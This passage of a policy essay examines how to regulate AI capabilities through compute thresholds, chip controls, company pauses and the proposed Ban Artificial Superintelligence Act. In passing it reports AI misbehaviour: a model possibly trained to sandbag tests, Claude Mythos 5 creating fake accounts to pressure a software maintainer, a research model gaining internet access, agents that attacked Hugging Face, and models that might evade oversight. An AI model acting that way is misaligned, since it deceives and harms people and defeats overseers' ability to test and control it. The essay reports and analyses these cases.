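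Thresholds based on training compute also don't count the computing a model does when it answers a question, which is another source of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a combined index of tests had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computing for each answer.

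Lawmakers could use test scores instead of compute. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* puts models on a common scale and distinguishes gains due to more compute from those due to better software. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a developer could train its model to do badly on the test to stay below a threshold, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Compute is still useful as a first filter if officials revise the threshold often and can add models that fall below it. The European Commission can already do that, and California's law requires an annual review of its definitions.

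### Chips and data centers

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits with what he says about individual models, because researchers need many chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Limiting a country's total supply of chips could therefore slow its AI progress even if limiting each training run did not.

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, partly to prevent what it considers misuse, such as surveillance and human rights abuses, as Anderljung and Hazell explain. The first rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained V3 on them. The government closed that gap a year after the first rules. Grunewald and Fist of the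 Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had also brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in the previous year.

American policy has also changed direction. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Some members of Congress want tighter limits. A bipartisan Senate bill on exports of advanced technology has been with the banking committee since April 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

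People disagree about whether the chip controls have worked because nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built without them. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the embargo on chips, not a lack of money. Yet by December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public American one. That small gap could mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese developers would have caught up or taken the lead without them.

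Data centers are a broader target. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). A moratorium would be easy to enforce, since data centers are hard to hide. But it would fail Anderljung and Hazell's third condition, because the same data center can store a hospital's records and serve an AI laboratory.

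### Companies that stopped themselves

The clearest restrictions on capabilities so far have come from a company. OpenAI interrupted its own work several times in 2026:

- In July it suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed, and that the company used those failures to write new tests.
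- In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some training, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).
- From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.
- In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

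At one point OpenAI paused a major training run because of cyber risks, and many other jobs had to wait until it had moved them to more secure systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that safety work had priority in the move.

These decisions had visible results. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. Under the August procedures, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Fortune reports that staff must stop the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. In November the company said a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. However, the response times are targets and capacities, and outsiders have no figures on how often the system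 catches a real violation.

The delays were short. The two pauses with known lengths totaled about 25 days, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping".

A company can stop a release faster than any legislature can, and it knows its own models best. But it also designs the tests, judges the results and decides what to do about a failure, while its competitors keep working. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal standards can stop a release, at least for a few weeks. We can infer little from it about what would happen if the company needed the failed model to stay in the lead.

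### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a law to replace such voluntary restraint. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system. The ban and the pause have different triggers.

#### What the ban covers

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, differs from the text they introduced on 23 September. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text. In both versions, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two tests.

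| | Early summary | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
| Danger | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

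The change from matching people to exceeding them matters because someone could argue that a chatbot that writes, translates and programs about as well as a person already matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later wording is stricter, but a court would still have to choose which tasks to test and which people to compare. Today's models beat an average adult on many written tests, but the best expert in each field would be a far higher standard.

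The second test concerns what a system could do, whatever its makers intend. Nobody can check that by letting the system try, so officials would have to infer it from smaller abilities. The bill therefore also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

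- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Under the bill, no one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of these traits.

#### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, so the bill would cover GPT-4. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause only on more powerful systems. Stan explains that the bill's pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development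 and get final approval before releasing a system publicly.

The "temporary" AI pause could last a long time because its end is tied to the department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, but the Senate didn't confirm its first director until July 2013. Anyone who wanted the AI pause to continue could try to keep the department understaffed.

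The department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, but federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for an unauthorized person who makes an atomic weapon.

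The threat of prison solves one problem with liability, which is that a firm risking $10 trillion of harm can lose only its own assets. Its managers can be imprisoned however little the firm owns. The threat is less useful if managers can't tell what the law forbids, and according to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

#### Whether existing AI is already illegal

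Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. It cites the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. METR supplied further evidence in November 2026, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People might disagree about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill would also ban systems that automate it.

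The objection is right about the bill's text. Deception is an even clearer case, since Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer during AISI's test. The ban on possession might also apply to a student who has downloaded an open-weight model that can hack. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want it read as broadly as possible.

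The draft could be read to let companies repair existing models instead of destroying them, because the department's duties include supervising the removal of dangerous abilities. But no one knows how to remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to find the same flaws for a defender. A better draft could set a limit for each trait and specify who measures it.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. The existing bill would be a poor starting point because it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

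#### The case for not waiting

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Time on the day the bill was introduced that governments should act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The article's headline, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), implies the assumption behind his argument that the chance to prohibit superintelligence may disappear. Anyone who thinks the first serious failure could be irreversible has good reason to accept a vague law now rather than wait for a precise one.

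The sponsors also say they are only holding companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. This was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its first training pause two weeks earlier. Some people inside the companies agree with the sponsors. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

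Miotti's argument supports acting early, but people who accept it can still choose a different rule. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years. He opposes the permanent ban because he thinks it is too broad, would leave the United States behind and takes too little account of how hard intelligence is to measure. He prefers a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which would let developers build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them.

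This might stop nearly as much work as the ban in the short run, because nobody can yet show such a thing for a superintelligence. But a company would benefit from solving the problem, whereas under the ban it would also have to persuade Congress to change the law.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes some AI law more likely, but President Trump could still veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

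### A treaty, or a ban on jet engines

Even a strict American law would not bind China. Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and the bill directs the government to seek such an agreement. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has also proposed a treaty. Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons as a precedent.

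A treaty would answer the objection that restraint only helps a rival, if each side could verify that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles and might be able to count advanced chips, but they can't count algorithms, which Kaplan's evidence implies matter more each year. A treaty that limited chips would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a permitted 10²⁵ operations would achieve as much after two years as 3.6 × 10²⁶ did at the start.

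Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks such efforts are premature and has compared them with banning jet engines. In a 2024 post he imagined someone in 1925 demanding ways to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of people across an ocean at nearly the speed of sound. No such aircraft existed then, and engineers later made jets safe by building and improving them over decades.

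The history of jets partly supports him. Britain's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. In 1925, nobody could have written a useful rule about that kind of metal fatigue in airliners.

But the Comet needed a certificate before it could carry passengers, and the authorities withdrew that certificate after the second crash of 1954. They could do this because there were few Comets, all in known places, and each crash killed only the people aboard. None of this is true of an open-weight model. LeCun's comparison also depends on superintelligence being as distant as jet airliners were in 1925. He wrote that researchers did not yet have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house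 cat, which is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence that AI now speeds up the development of AI. His argument fits ordinary AI products better, because companies can test, withdraw and improve them.

### Rules that combine both approaches

Several of the laws already mix the two approaches. The EU's AI Act bans some uses, regulates others, and sets duties for the largest models regardless of how they are used. California uses compute and revenue to determine which companies must publish safety plans, and it requires reports to the state when incidents occur. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of these requirements. Cappelletti reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up another state law, on independent oversight of AI companies.

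Newsom's record shows how hard it is to regulate AI without using capability to decide which models are covered. In 2024 he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it selected models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later imposes lighter duties but still uses compute to select models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the Californian and European requirements with one process for what California calls catastrophic risks and Europe calls systemic risks. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. Covering internal models is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and were not on sale, so a use rule aimed at customers would not have applied to them.

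Both approaches lack enforcement in some places. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary. In Europe, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A revised directive on defective products partly fills the gap. It treats software as a product, so victims don't have to prove negligence, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

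### What anyone has measured

The observed effects of these rules are modest. Character.AI changed its product for teenagers, large developers published safety frameworks, OpenAI postponed a model by a few weeks, and some Chinese developers had to use slower chips. No one has shown that any of these measures reduced the number of people harmed by AI. Both the Californian law and the EU's duties for large models applied when the July break-in happened, although the European Commission could not fine anyone under those duties until August.

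One failure doesn't show that the rules are useless, any more than the *Sultana* explosion showed that boiler inspection was. Langlois and colleagues had 36 years of data on steamboats and struggled to separate the effect of the law from the effect of better pumps. The EU's list of banned uses has been in force for only 22 months and California's law for 11, and the models changed several times in that period.

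The larger claims on both sides are forecasts. Perault expects rules on development to leave consumers with fewer AI products to choose from, and Marcus expects a ban to leave the United States behind. Sanders thinks that without a ban, AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Within a few years, researchers could compare the number of new AI companies in places with different rules. It would be harder to tell whether a ban had prevented a catastrophe, because researchers couldn't know whether one would have happened without it.
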